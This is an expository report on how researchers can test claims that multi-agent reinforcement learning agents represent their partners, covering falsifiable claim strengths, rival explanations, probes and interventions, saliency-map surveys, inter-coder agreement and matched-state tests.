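# Trajectories, attention maps and embedding plots as evidence that an agent represents other agents

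## What it means for an agent to represent other agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error to act in an environment they share with other programs or people, such as a video game, a warehouse full of robots or a simulated kitchen. Researchers often report that one of these programs has learned to represent the others, meaning that its neural network holds information about a teammate's goals, abilities or likely next action. Such a claim is hard to check because the inside of a neural network is a long list of unlabeled numbers.

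A social representation is an internal state of an agent that carries information about another agent, such as its goal, ability, habits or beliefs. In this report, "partner" means the other agent, whether it cooperates or competes, and "rival" means a partner that competes.

### Agents, policies and reward

The standard textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes an agent as anything that takes in information about its environment and picks actions that change it. The agent picks actions according to its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent has observed so far. For example, an agent playing a cook in front of an empty pot might fetch an onion with probability 0.7, fetch a plate with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.1.

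The agent learns this rule from rewards, which are numbers the designer assigns to certain events, say +1 for each soup served. The agent starts with more or less random actions and plays many episodes, or complete runs from start to finish. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. The algorithm usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a soup served 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one served now. The recorded sequence of states, observations and actions in one episode is a trajectory.

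The reward for soup makes no mention of partners. They matter only because the number of soups depends on what they do.

### Why an agent must infer a partner's properties

Agents often have only partial observation of their environment, as when a wall hides half of a simulated kitchen. Even an agent that could see the whole kitchen would not see its partner's goal, ability or beliefs. The kitchen's state includes where everyone stands and what each pot contains, but what the partner is trying to do depends on the partner's own network or program, which the agent cannot access.

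The remaining evidence is behaviour. If someone walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again, an onlooker can infer that the person is hungry and looking for food. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this as its first example. Like most inferences of its kind, this one is uncertain. A partner that stands still in the kitchen may be slow, waiting for the soup to cook, or unable to see the free counter. A single observation rarely shows which, so an agent that adapts to its partner generally needs to combine observations over time.

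*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next action, its current goal, or the class its behaviour belongs to, such as "aggressive" or "defensive".

### Hidden states and embeddings

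Many agents carry information from one moment to the next in a recurrent neural network. At each step the network combines the new observation x(t) with its previous vector of activations h(t−1) and computes a new vector:

h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1))

This vector is the hidden state. In a recurrent network it serves as memory, because earlier observations can affect the current action only through it, unless the designer feeds them in again.

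A cook might share a kitchen with a partner, where only the partner brings onions. At each step, one number in the cook's hidden state becomes 0.9 times its old value, plus 0.1 if an onion has just landed in the pot. This number settles between 0.47 and 0.53 with a fast partner, who delivers an onion every second step, and between 0.06 and 0.15 with a slow partner, who delivers one every tenth step. After ten minutes, the cook's hidden state therefore differs according to the partner, even if the kitchen looks identical at that moment. The policy can use this difference, for instance by fetching plates early when the number is above 0.3 and washing up first when it is below.

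In a trained network, the learning algorithm would have set the 0.9 and the 0.1, and the same information might well be spread across many numbers instead of stored in one. But the toy version shows how a memory can come to encode a partner's speed without being designed to.

The example also shows how the claim can go wrong. If the partner is replaced with a conveyor belt that drops an onion every second step, the number again settles around 0.5, because the cook's memory tracks the rate at which onions arrive. In a kitchen with one partner and no belt, that rate carries information about the partner, so it meets the minimal definition of a social representation. But it falls well short of a model of the partner as a separate agent with its own abilities. "The cook tracks onions" is therefore a rival explanation, meaning one that accounts for the same evidence without the agent having the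 claimed representation. The rest of the memory vector may also reflect other differences. After ten minutes with a fast partner, the kitchen has served more soups and the cook probably stands in a different spot. Soup count and position are nuisance variables, which could make the two memory vectors differ even if neither contained information about speed.

An embedding is a vector that a network computes to stand for something, here usually a partner or an episode with that partner. Ideally, similar partners have vectors that are close together. Some networks are designed to compute partner embeddings, but a researcher can also make one afterwards, for example by averaging the cook's hidden state over the last minute of an episode.

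### Built-in and emergent partner models

Some designers give the agent a separate module that models others. Albrecht and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which an encoder network turns the agent's observations so far into a short vector, and a decoder network uses that vector to predict how likely the partner is to choose each of its possible actions. During training, the designers record the partner's actions. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the action the partner took. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. As the loss falls, the encoder's vector comes to hold information that helps predict the partner, and the policy receives this vector as an additional input.

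Modules differ in what they are trained to predict about other agents. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a module for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, that estimates which of several predefined intentions a partner has, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The game environment supplies the correct answers during training. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate observer that computes one embedding for an agent's lasting character and another for its present mental state. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) train four encoders in parallel, which predict a rival's actions, the rival's observations, future states of the environment and the agent's own future rewards. Another layer learns how to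 combine them. They argue that no single target captures intent in every setting, because rock-paper-scissors depends on the next move, while strong chess depends on positions further ahead. So even a vector designed to represent intention holds only the aspect of intention that its designers chose to train.

Other agents have no such module and learn from reward alone, so partners influence them only through experience in training. If such an agent represents other agents, it learned to do so during training, presumably because this helped it earn reward. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) reports this outcome in Overcooked for agents with a general-purpose memory of 128 numbers.

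Albrecht and Stone make a related distinction between explicit modelling, which produces predictions about another agent, and implicit modelling, which encodes aspects of that agent in some other structure. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. For example, a poker program that chooses among prepared strategies, each of which works well against one kind of opponent, models its opponents implicitly, even though a designer may have deliberately included every strategy. Their observation that explicit models are easier to examine directly still applies to both distinctions.

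An emergent representation needs more evidence because, unlike a built-in module, it has no output that a researcher can score against what the partner did and no known place where the information should be. The researcher has to search a vector of 128 numbers that also holds the cook's position, the state of the pots and the time since the last soup, and that search can turn up a pattern by chance.

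An agent can earn high reward without representing its partner. It may have learned a routine that suits almost every partner, or it may react only to what is in view, such as by fetching a plate whenever a pot is full, whoever filled it. An observer would see smooth teamwork in both cases. A designer who adds a module for representing the partner can point to the loss that trained the network to encode the partner. An agent trained on reward alone has no such loss, so whether it represents its partner at all is still in question.

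Built-in modules also call for some caution. If every partner in training begins by fetching onions, a decoder can predict the onion without distinguishing between partners. Even when a low loss shows that the module's vector contains information about the partner, the policy may not use it.

### Theory of mind

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to recognise that these may differ from one's own. The best-known measure is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for the toy, and checks that the child has followed the story by asking where the toy is now and where it was at the start. Sally will look in the basket, because she falsely believes the toy is still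 there. According to Mao and colleagues, children begin to understand desires and intentions at 14 to 18 months and false beliefs at around three or four, but their understanding of false beliefs does not become fully stable until five or six.

In machine learning, the term covers a wide range of achievements, and representing a partner's speed is among the simplest. Speed is a steady property that shows directly in events. The cook above needed only one number that rises and falls with the onions, and that number doesn't require the partner to have a view of the world. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe the representations in their study as relatively simple.

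A false belief is harder to represent because it conflicts with the facts. Suppose the partner leaves an onion in the left cupboard and goes out, and someone moves it to the right cupboard. A cook that keeps track only of the onion will expect the partner to go right. A cook that represents the partner's belief keeps a separate record of where the partner last saw the onion, leaves that record unchanged when the onion is moved in the partner's absence, and expects the partner to go left. A cook could also make this prediction with a simpler rule, that partners return to the place where they last put something, so even a correct prediction needs follow-up cases, such as one in which the partner watches the onion being moved. Showing that an agent represents speed therefore shows very little about whether it could represent belief.

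### Three kinds of qualitative evidence

Researchers often support claims about social representations with material that a reader judges by eye. Three kinds are common, and each displays something different.

A described trajectory is an account of one or a few episodes, given in words, as a video or as a strip of images. It shows behaviour, such as a cook that stops waiting at the pot and starts washing up after its partner has been late twice. It doesn't directly show the network, so any claim about a representation is an inference from what the agent did.

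Attention maps come from networks that handle each partner or object as a separate input. For each input, the network computes a value vector and an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that vector goes into the result. The weights of one head (one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel) sum to 1, so with three partners they might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a given moment. The map shows how strongly the network draws on each input by displaying these weights as shades of colour or lines of varying thickness. It does not show what the network takes from an input, whether the partner's position or something closer to a goal.

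Embedding plots show the agent's internal vectors. The researcher collects hidden states or embeddings from many episodes, uses projection to reduce each to two coordinates, and draws it as a dot coloured by some property of the partner. Clusters of one colour suggest that the vectors differ with that property. A series of plots can show how the clusters change within an episode, as the agent sees more of its partner, or across checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. In the kitchen, the dots for fast and slow partners should start out mixed, and may or may not separate as onions arrive.

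Trajectories, attention maps and embedding plots are easy to produce. Simulators can record trajectories as they run, the network already computes attention weights, and saving hidden states takes disk space and a few lines of code. A new experiment with new partners is harder because it may require retraining the agent from scratch.

Watching episodes also reveals things that nobody thought to measure. Someone who watches twenty of them may notice that the cook blocks slow partners from the stove, or that it has found a fault in the game that makes partners irrelevant. Neither would show in the success rate, which counts only soups.

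Watching an episode can suggest a hypothesis and a way to test it. A cook that begins to wash up when its partner slows down may be tracking the partner's speed, or it may be responding to the empty pot. A researcher can test these explanations by building a kitchen where the partner stays slow but a conveyor belt keeps the pot full, because they predict different behaviour there.

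## Stating the claim so that it can fail

The conveyor-belt kitchen can test the claim that "the cook models its partner" only if the researcher decides beforehand which result would count against it. As worded, the claim is too loose for that. It looks right if the cook changes its routine when the partner slows down, but if the routine stays the same, someone can still say that the cook modelled the partner and found the difference unimportant. The researcher has to say which of several things the claim means before it is falsifiable, that is, before any conceivable observation could show it to be false.

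### Four strengths of claim

It could mean any of these, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- The behaviour claim: the agent's behaviour varies with the partner.
- The information claim: the agent's hidden state carries information about the partner.
- The use claim: the agent uses that information when it chooses actions.
- The transfer claim: what the agent uses is a general property of partners, such as speed, and it carries over to partners the agent has never met.

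To test the behaviour claim, a researcher runs the same cook from the same starting positions several hundred times with a fast partner and several hundred times with a slow one. The claim is false if the cook does the same things equally often with both. Any finite sample will show some difference, so the researcher should specify the behaviour and the size of the effect in advance. For example, the researcher might predict that the cook will start washing up within the first minute at least 20 percentage points more often with the slow partner. Even then, the claim is easy to satisfy. The cook that fetches a plate whenever a pot is full would pass, because its pots fill sooner with a fast partner.

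The information claim is about the network's hidden state. A researcher can test it by training a linear probe, a simple linear model that predicts the partner's speed from the hidden state, and evaluating the probe on episodes not used in its training. If fast and slow partners are equally common, a probe that is right no more than half the time does no better than guessing, which counts against the claim. The claim should name the kind of probe, because a linear one can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. A cook that passes this test has a social representation in the minimal sense but may never act on it, so the information claim can be true when the behaviour claim is false.

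Only an intervention can test the use claim. The researcher takes the cook's hidden state after ten minutes with a slow partner and replaces the part that differs between partners with values from episodes with a fast one, leaving the kitchen as it is. If the cook carries on washing up, that part of the hidden state made no difference to the decision. If the cook goes to fetch plates instead, the experiment shows that the change is sufficient to shift behaviour under the tested conditions, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. It doesn't show that the network has no other route to the same decision.

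Testing the transfer claim requires unfamiliar partners that break the correlations present in training. Suppose every fast partner in training entered through the left door and every slow one through the right. The researcher can then test the cook with a new fast partner that enters through the right door. If the cook still treats this partner as slow after the onions have started to arrive quickly, it has learned to rely on the door. The researcher would learn almost nothing from another fast partner on the left, because the cook could respond correctly by using either the door or the partner's speed.

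### Rival explanations

Five rival explanations come up often enough that a researcher should write down a prediction for each before running anything.

The agent may be following a fixed habit or convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on a lever and score perfectly, although an agent that always pulls the same lever holds no information about anyone. The same happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and depend on hints. Agents trained in self-play, where one agent controls both players, averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partner and 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. One agent hinted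 at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". An agent that models its partners should start badly with a stranger and improve as it sees more of the stranger's play, whereas an agent with a fixed convention should keep playing the same way and keep failing.

However, a fall in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, as Fukushima and Puphal (2026) note in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, but not what the convention was or where the players used it. For every card played in Hanabi, they calculate the chance of failure from what the rules guarantee the player knows, and compare the average with the actual failure rate. Agents trained to read hints literally failed 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted, and agents trained to read more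 into them failed up to 21.68 points less often. Fukushima and Puphal then blocked plays in situations where this gap was large. Blocking any frequent play disturbs the game, so they compared the loss in score with the loss from blocking equally frequent plays at random. Blocking a single situation lowered the score little more than random blocking did, because the blocked plays partly reappeared in other situations. Blocking several at once lowered it by 1.84 points, against 0.77 for the single blocks added together. The same could happen inside a network that stores a partner's speed in two places, so a single intervention that has no effect is weak grounds for rejecting the use claim.

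A surface cue is something visible that happens to go with the property of interest, as the rate of onions goes with the partner's speed. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which an agent could rely on such a cue. The agent shares a grid with a dominant agent that does not learn. It earns +1000 for eating food that the dominant agent cannot see and −1000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see. An agent that does well might work out what the dominant agent sees, or it might react only to the direction the dominant agent faces. To separate the two, a researcher can leave the dominant agent where it is, facing east, and move the food from in front of it to behind it. An agent that works out what the dominant agent sees should now go for the food, while one that reacts to direction alone should not change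 its behaviour. Labash and colleagues let the food and the dominant agent start anywhere in the same 5-by-5 area, so an agent that reacts to direction alone loses reward during training.

Their task also illustrates the case where the information is already explicit in the observation. Whenever the dominant agent is in view, the agent's input includes a map of its position and four numbers for its orientation. A probe that finds the orientation in the hidden state may therefore have found a copy of the input. If so, a probe trained on the current input alone should do just as well, and the orientation should vanish from the hidden state when the agent turns away. If the agent has remembered the orientation, the hidden state should still carry it after the dominant agent is out of view. This is possible because the network has a memory layer of 128 cells.

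The fourth explanation is that the probe may be detecting the agent's own plan. If a cook usually washes up when its partner is slow, its hidden state differs with slow partners partly because it is about to wash up, and a probe can use that difference to predict the partner's speed. To test this, the researcher can compare only moments at which the cook takes the same next ten actions with either partner. If the hidden state holds only the plan, the probe should do no better than chance at these moments. The minimal claim would still hold, because a plan that depends on the partner carries information about the partner. But it would be misleading to say that the cook represents its partner's speed when its hidden state represents only that it will wash up next.

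Progress through the task can produce the same pattern, because the soup count rises faster with a fast partner. A researcher can check this by comparing kitchens with fast and slow partners when each has served six soups. A difference due to progress should then disappear. But the kitchen with the fast partner reaches six soups earlier, so a hidden state that only counts time steps would still differ. The researcher therefore also needs to compare the kitchens at the same time step. If the hidden states differ in the same way in both comparisons, neither the soup count nor elapsed time alone can explain the difference.

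### How often researchers have tested their claims

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed the use of saliency maps in reinforcement learning. These are images that highlight the parts of a game screen that matter most to a network's output. The review covered 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used these maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, but very few of the claims had been tested.

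| Type of saliency map | How it finds what matters | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | Blurs a region and measures the change in the policy | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | Masks an object and measures the change in estimated future reward | 5 | 4 | 2 |
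| Attention | Displays the network's own attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat the highlighted areas as what the agent focuses on, and 40 go on to explain its behaviour. None of the nine attention-based claims came with a further experiment. Researchers ran only three tests, all simple. In one, they added a pellet beside a path that a Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent ignored it and kept to the path. In another, they inverted the formation in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In the third, they played several more episodes of the diving game Seaquest and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation, as they had suspected because it seemed to ignore the oxygen meter. All three tests were of claims that the agent had failed to learn something, and none were of claims that credited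 it with an ability.

Some claims could hardly have been shown to be false. One is that the Seaquest agent noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone might show that a network had not "misunderstood" something. Other claims would have been easy to check. In 2017, Greydanus and colleagues suggested that a Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. Changing the opponent would test that, but the survey lists no such experiment.

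These figures describe papers from 2015 to 2019, nearly all about Atari games, in which any other characters follow the game's own program. No later survey seems to have repeated the count for reinforcement learning, and *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) still cites the 2019 result. There is even less information on agents that learn among other agents. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability in that field "anecdotal", apparently meaning that there is little of it.

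The closest later counts come from neighbouring fields and measure slightly different things. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims about network internals, from 50 papers, with what the methods could support. In 53.5% of cases, or 47% under a more conservative coding, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supported. A typical case is a probe result reported as "the model encodes X". Language models did the coding with only partial human checks, and Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures loose vocabulary and shouldn't count against the findings themselves. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found no falsifiability test in any of ten papers on network internals, though three contained a partial sensitivity analysis. They chose the ten papers by hand, so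 the result doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

Checking whether explanations are faithful to the network has probably become more common since 2019, but stating the claim precisely is still rare. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024. It found that 56% claimed to check faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to explain.

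### A sentence form for the hypothesis

Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern for claims based on saliency:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

X is a set of things in the game that a person can name, R is what the network has supposedly learned to compute from the pixels, and B is a pattern of actions over time. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks, a popular claim was that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. In the recommended form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partially complete tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel. If this is right, the tunnel should stay highlighted when the whole wall moves sideways. When Atrey and colleagues moved the wall, the highlighting on the tunnel weakened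 after a shift to the left and strengthened after a shift to the right, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

"The agent watches its rival" is a social claim that also needs to be restated so that it can fail. High attention weights on the rival seem to confirm it, and low ones can be explained by saying that the rival didn't matter at that moment. In the task from Labash and colleagues, where the rival is the dominant agent, the restated claim could be that the rival's position and orientation are salient, so the agent has learned to identify whether the rival can see the food and takes it only when the rival cannot.

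The researcher can test the claim by turning the rival round. Its field of view covers 180 degrees, so a half-turn takes food that was in front of it out of sight, while the food and both agents stay where they are. Moving the rival to another square would be a worse test, because it might also open or block a path to the food. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it changes other relevant things along with its target. They also warn that repeated interventions are poorly suited to agents with memory, so the researcher should turn the rival before the episode begins. The researcher might predict that, over 500 starting positions, the agent will take hidden food at least 80% of the time and visible food at most 20% of the time. If the two rates are about equal, the claim is false, even if the saliency map strongly highlights the rival. The part of the claim about salience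 can also fail separately, as it did for enemies in the maze game Amidar, where the highlighting did not grow stronger as enemies came closer.

The form does not include alternative explanations, so the researcher has to add them. An agent could pass the half-turn test with a geometric rule, such as "leave food alone if it lies on the side the rival faces". Putting a wall between the rival and the food can distinguish this rule from one based on sight, because the rival still faces the food but cannot see it. An agent that identifies what the rival can see should take the food, while one that follows the geometric rule should leave it. If the agent never met a wall in training, leaving the food would refute the transfer claim, but the use claim could still be true of the open grid where the agent learned.

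## Choosing and reading trajectories

After writing down the hypothesis, the researcher must choose which episodes to watch. A trained cook may have played ten thousand, and a paper has room to describe one or two. If a striking piece of teamwork happens by luck in 1% of episodes, a researcher who watches 300 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A description of that episode could be accurate in every detail without showing what the agent usually does.

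### Sampling and coding episodes

To guard against this, the researcher fixes a sampling rule before watching any episodes. For example, the rule might be to pick 50 successful and 50 failed episodes at random. The sample needs failures because a habit of stopping at the pot can explain the cook's success only if it is less common when the cook fails.

Sampling equal numbers of successes and failures makes them easy to compare but distorts the overall rate of a behavior. Suppose the cook succeeds in 90% of all its episodes, and stops at the pot in 40 of the 50 sampled successes and 10 of the 50 sampled failures. It stops in half the sample, but its rate over all episodes is about 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

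Studies of language-model agents, which are programs that act through text written by a language model, differ in what they sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) looks only at discussions that ended in a wrong answer. This suits the paper's aim of following errors through several rounds of discussion, and the paper acknowledges that it misses problems in correct discussions. But without correct discussions for comparison, it can't show whether a fault is more common when the answer is wrong, and a fault that is just as common in correct discussions can hardly explain the wrong answers.

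*MASIF* (2026) covers 1,828 trajectories, both successful and failed. A language model searched them for faults in how the agents worked, and two people then audited a random sample of 45, with five from each combination of system and benchmark. They found 21 faults that the model had missed. Both auditors found five of these, but only one auditor found each of the other 16, so even careful human readers miss many faults.

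The next step is to write a coding scheme, a list of labels with a rule for applying each one. An episode might get the label "waits for partner" if the cook stands still for at least five steps beside a pot that is short of onions. The rule should also cover awkward cases, such as a cook that stands still because its partner is blocking the way.

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme for describing what agents do. Two of them first used 30 sentences from research papers to find and discuss unclear definitions. They then finalized the scheme and independently coded 20 new sentences. This order was sensible because agreement on the first 30 would have partly reflected their discussion.

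Coders should also work blind, without knowing which condition each episode comes from. *Aegis* (2025) inserted known errors into multi-agent trajectories and asked three experts to classify them without knowing which error each trajectory contained. Blinding is harder in the kitchen, because anyone watching can see that the partner is slow. But the simulator can redraw the episode without the partner, and coders need to see only the cook and the pot to apply the rule above.

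### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people then label every sampled episode independently. The share of episodes on which they agree is a flattering measure, since even two people who label at random will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders label 100 episodes as follows:

| | Coder B: waits for partner | Coder B: does not wait | Total |
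|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: waits for partner | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Coder A: does not wait | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 episodes, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each uses the label "waits" 60% of the time. If they did so independently of what happened in the episode, both would choose "waits" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both would choose "does not wait" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Expected agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. Researchers conventionally call this moderate agreement, and it means the coders achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

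Kappa can be low even when the coders nearly always agree. If each applies the label to 95 of 100 episodes and they agree on 92, expected agreement is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16. Each coder has found five episodes in which the cook doesn't wait, but only one episode is in both sets. A claim about when the cook stops waiting would rest on those few episodes.

The researcher should report kappa separately for each label, because some labels are much harder to apply than others. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts coded runs in which language-model agents worked together. On whether agents had made up values, the experts had a Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders, of 0.398. On another label, the two experts who agreed most closely had a Cohen's kappa of 0.832.

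Language models now do much of this coding, with mixed results. In *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026), a model sorted messages between three agents into five categories and agreed well with human coders, with a kappa of 0.88 on messages that were not examples in its prompt. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model and a person labelled the same 56 steps, and kappa was 0.43 for retrieving information, 0.22 for planning and 0.11 for exchanging information with the outside world. Good agreement in one study is therefore weak evidence of good agreement under a different scheme, and researchers need to check their own model's labels against human coding.

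A label can also promise more than it delivers. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, started from a public collection of trajectories in which earlier coders had marked cases of "inter-agent misalignment". The label covers agents that fail to track, interpret or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions, so it sounds like a ready-made list of failures to represent a partner. Ishfaq and Melo checked whether each trajectory contained:

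- a partner with an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge;
- another agent that acted without taking it into account;
- enough evidence to say what the agent should have done instead;
- a clear question and answer about the case.

Ishfaq and Melo first set aside 258 trajectories in which the "partner" was a program that only ran code and had no beliefs to track. Of the remaining 242, only 39 (16%) met all four conditions. In one of those 39, a supervising agent asked for account passwords although the agent operating Spotify needed an access token.

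The two coders agreed on 17 of the 18 trajectories, giving a high kappa of 0.92. But they were the first author and the supervisor, who knew the purpose of the study, and eight of the 18 were the easy cases with the code-running program. On the other ten, kappa works out to about 0.84.

### Seeing intentions in moving shapes

Kappa measures how much coders agree, but they may agree because they make the same mistake. In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened.

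Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 saw living beings, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man arrives to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The two men fight, the first man follows the girl into a room, and she and the second man escape while the first breaks down the walls in a rage.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each was. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house to hide or to get away from the fight. Two coders drawn from this group would have agreed almost perfectly about the shapes' motives, even though the shapes were pieces of cardboard and had no motives.

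A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. Towards the end of the original film, the large triangle follows the other two shapes around the house, and almost everyone saw a chase. In reverse, the two small shapes follow the large triangle. Four students saw the small shapes chasing the large triangle, which they described as timid, cautious or guilty of wrongdoing. Five saw the large triangle leading the others, and described it as a bully, a dictator or a good businessman. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers can't tell a motive from the movement itself and take it from the events before and after.

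Someone who watches the cook follow its partner across the kitchen is in much the same position. The cook may look helpful after a scene of teamwork and obstructive after a collision. The label "waits for partner" already contains a motive, so "stands at unfilled pot" would be safer. But Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chase" to describe their film, because a purely geometrical account would have been too hard to follow.

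### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades about a related problem. A chimpanzee that hides something from a rival may understand what the rival can see, or it may know only how rivals behave when they face a certain way.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that anecdotes can't settle this. They accept that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what another animal will do next. They doubt that chimpanzees also think about mental states. One of their examples is a low-ranking male who covers his erection with his hand while a dominant male is nearby. To reason that the dominant male can't see it, he would first have to register where the dominant male is and which way that male is facing. That information is enough to guide his hand, so the anecdote isn't evidence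 that he also thinks about what the dominant male can see.

Povinelli and Vonk make the same argument about a well-known set of experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited behind doors on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food in one of two cups. The subordinate then got a head start. It went for the food more often if the dominant had not watched the hiding. In another version, the experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had been absent, to test whether the subordinate would be bolder with an uninformed rival. Povinelli and Vonk argue that a simple rule would also produce this pattern, namely that a rival that was present and facing the food will probably go for it, and one that was absent probably won't.

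They think that further controls of this kind won't help, because every version gives the chimpanzee some visible behaviour to go on. Instead, they propose letting a chimpanzee try on two buckets. She sees nothing with the red one over her head, but can see through the blue one. She then meets two people wearing the buckets and can beg from either. If she prefers the person in blue, she has presumably used her own experience to work out who can see her. The test works only if the colours are arbitrary and she has never watched anyone else wearing the buckets.

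Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, replies that this experiment is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism. The chimpanzee may have learned that she can't reach for things while wearing the red bucket, and expect the same of others, without having any concept of seeing. Andrews suggests studying whether animals look for explanations when someone behaves oddly, instead of asking them to predict behaviour. The dispute continues, although Vonk (2020) says the field has become more willing to credit several species, including members of the crow and dog families, with human-like reasoning.

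Researchers who train artificial agents have the advantage of controlling everything the agent has experienced, so they can make sure that it has never met a partner in a red bucket. But a rule about behaviour may still be enough to explain what the agent does. An agent with the rule "rivals that faced the food will go for it" has a social representation in the minimal sense. The evidence would support "the agent tracks what its rival has faced", but not "the agent knows what its rival knows".

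### The matched-state test

The food experiments nevertheless have a useful design. At the moment of choice, the room and the food are the same in each condition, and only the rival's history or identity differs. A matched-state test applies this design to a trained agent. The researcher holds the physical situation fixed, varies only the partner's history or type, and compares the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions.

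To test whether the cook responds to its partner's speed, the researcher runs it for ten minutes with a fast partner and then, from the same start, for ten minutes with a slow one. A script controls the cook's movements in both runs, so its actions are identical while its hidden state continues to update. The researcher then sets both kitchens to the same positions, pots, soup count and time remaining, and runs a few more identical scripted steps in each so that the network's hidden state can adjust to the change. Matching the kitchens is easier with simple scripted partners, such as one that always goes to the same landmark.

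The researcher now reads the action probabilities directly from the policy. They might be:

| Next action | After a fast partner | After a slow partner | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a plate | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Fetch an onion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Wash up | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Total variation distance summarises the gap between the two distributions P and Q as half the sum of the absolute differences:

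TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Here it is ½ × 0.70 = 0.35. The measure runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no action in common. Someone who sees only the cook's next action and has to guess which of two equally likely partners it had can be right at most (1 + 0.35) / 2 = 67.5% of the time.

The researcher needs a baseline before calling 0.35 large, because two fast partners will also produce slightly different histories. Suppose that, over 200 matched states, the average distance is 0.31 between a fast and a slow partner but only 0.09 between two fast ones. Most of the 0.31 would then be associated with the partner's type. If the average between two fast partners were 0.30 instead, the cook would be reacting to incidental details of each run.

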